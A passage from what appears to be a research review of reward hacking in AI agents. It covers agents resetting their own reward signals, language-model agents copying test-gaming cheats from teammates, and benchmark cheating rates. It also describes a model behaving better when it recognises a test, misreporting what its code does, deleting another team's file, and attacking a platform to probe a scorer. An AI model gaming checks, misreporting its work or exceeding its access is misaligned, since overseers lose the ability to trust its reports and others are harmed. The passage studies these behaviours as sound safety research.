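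Agents in this setting solved the task in 11 of 20 runs without any needs and in all 20 with them. When the agents also had the free tamper action, which let them reset the needs, they solved it in only 1 of 20. Adding needs to help the agent learn was therefore worse here than leaving them out if the agent could reset them.

These results show a limitation of the incentive criteria, which describe optimal policies. On the simplified grid, free tampering was worth only about 0.012 more than the best plan without it, and the optimal policy still reached the goal. A path test would identify the needs as something the agent might influence, but it would not show that such a small gain could stop the agent from learning the task.

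Some agents without the tamper action also gamed their needs at a loss, by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up. This satisfied one need while the other two grew, and the agents typically ended an episode with a total between −1.3 and −1.5 from their needs. Metoyer used one learning algorithm and two small environments, so other learners might find the better plan.

### How cheating spreads between agents

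A language model can also learn a trick by reading about it. Vaid gave language model agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions told agents not to write special code for the test inputs or change the tests, and to stop and explain why if they could not complete the task. The models' weights stayed fixed throughout the experiments.

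When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Vaid traced much of the difference to a sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents not given it cheated in 4 of 68.

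After the first round, each agent could open a record of its teammates' code. Of the agents that saw a cheat labeled "accepted", 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

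In the typical cheat, the agent writes code that returns the wrong answer the test expects, and the test itself runs unchanged. This is gaming, whereas editing the test file would be tampering. Vaid's definition of cheating covers both, so the overall rates do not measure how often agents tampered with the tests.

Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, or they may learn from the record how to pass a test that correct code cannot pass. To compare these explanations, Vaid changed the label and kept the cheat the same. When a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated.

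The label clearly matters, but it cannot explain why agents copied a rejected cheat. Seeing a working method probably explains much of that copying. Agents also cheated in 14 percent of cases after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, compared with none when the record was empty. Those agents had not seen a cheat they could copy or an acceptance they could take as permission, so learning that honest work fails may have been enough to make them cheat.

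Cheating carried over to new problems, but mainly within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. The model was the same throughout, so the change was mostly in the agent's context.

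Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. On the first problem, the cheating rate rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, and the others 2 percent. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the rate reached only 12 percent. In a team experiment, warnings were much less effective when the record marked the cheat as accepted. After the warning, 82 percent of agents still cheated, compared with 20 percent when the cheat had no label.

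All of these tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, the testing company Gray Swan launched a public record of how AI models behave on safety tests. Its reward hacking benchmark measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In the table, the figure for Gemini 4 Neon comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and the others come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

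| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest cheating rates, but these rates include more than tampering with the scorer. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the benchmark also counts reaching a goal in a way that undermines it and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. This was a serious mistake, but the agent did not interfere with its reward channel.

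Other results suggest that newer models behave better. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But in July, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

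Unverified reports from ordinary use do separate the two kinds of behaviour. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects public complaints about AI agents and uses a language model to label them. Of 3,607 incidents, 217 are labelled "reward hacking" and 45 "test tampering", though an incident can have several labels. Users can report only what they notice, so the count may miss successful tampering.

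Detection is a problem for benchmarks too, because human inspectors and AI judges both make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) addresses this by planting exploits that a program can detect automatically. This makes the counts more reliable, but a model might recognise a planted exploit as a trap.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gives some evidence that this happens. The LessWrong post describes a task with a tempting shortcut, which Claude Fable 5.2 took in 34 percent of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same sentence hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls these results very tentative, since they come from a couple of days' work.

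The same post gives average cheating rates of about 10 percent for Fable 5.2 and 30 percent for Opus 5.5 on another benchmark, although Gray Swan measured 4.1 percent for both. A cheating rate therefore depends heavily on the tasks and on what counts as cheating. peralice first suspected that the automatic graders had wrongly flagged Fable 5.2, but a closer look showed that the model's descriptions of its solutions gave different numbers from those in its code, and the differences materially changed what the solutions did.

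### Pursuit of reward or trained habit

In most of these experiments, the researchers presented the agent with an opportunity to interfere with its reward. Africa and Ting asked for a grade, Metoyer made tampering one of seven actions, and some of the agents in REALab needed help to discover that they could tamper. The 7 percent of Vaid's single agents that cheated without an example devised the trick themselves, but they could read the faulty test. The clearest case of agents looking for a way to influence their scores was unplanned. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding the scorer, not at stealing answers.

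It is harder to tell whether a system pursues reward or repeats behaviour that reward has strengthened, and Cohen and Turner disagree on this point. The self-grading and tamper-action results fit both accounts, because both accounts predict that training on a different reward will produce different behaviour. For example, when Metoyer increased the penalty for tampering, the agents that tampered less had trained under the new penalty from the start. If an already trained agent had stopped tampering as soon as it learned of the new penalty, that would have been better evidence that it was pursuing reward.

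A more informative experiment keeps the model fixed and changes the information it has about its score. Vaid's audit line comes close to this. An agent pursuing only acceptance should be wary of a cheat that had led to a reversal and a penalty, yet 68 percent of agents copied it. This looks more like imitation than pursuit of acceptance, but an agent might also have reasoned that the automatic tests would still accept its code and that another audit was unlikely.

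The drop in Fable 5.2's cheating is similarly ambiguous. A model that pursued good marks would stop cheating once it learned that someone was measuring its behaviour. But training could also have given Fable 5.2 a habit of behaving well whenever a task looks like a test. The result counts against a fixed habit of taking shortcuts, but it fits both explanations.

Researchers can also train a model to pursue reward and study it directly. *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic has done this to see how bad such a model could become. According to InternetUA, an Anthropic study from August 2026 found that models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. These results help to show how dangerous reward-seeking could be. Turner's prediction that ordinary training won't spontaneously produce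 a reward optimiser doesn't cover models that developers deliberately train to seek reward, so these results don't contradict it.

Lower cheating rates do not refute Cohen's argument either, because he expects weaker agents to behave well if they can foresee being shut down. Good behaviour during a test could come from better training or from recognising the test. Evaluators can reduce this ambiguity by using tasks whose flaws nobody planted. peralice gave Fable 5.2 one such task, a programming benchmark problem, and raised the target score to make it hard to reach honestly. Fable 5.2 exploited the task's flaws by doing an unusual amount of work outside the timed function and tailoring its code to the evaluation data.
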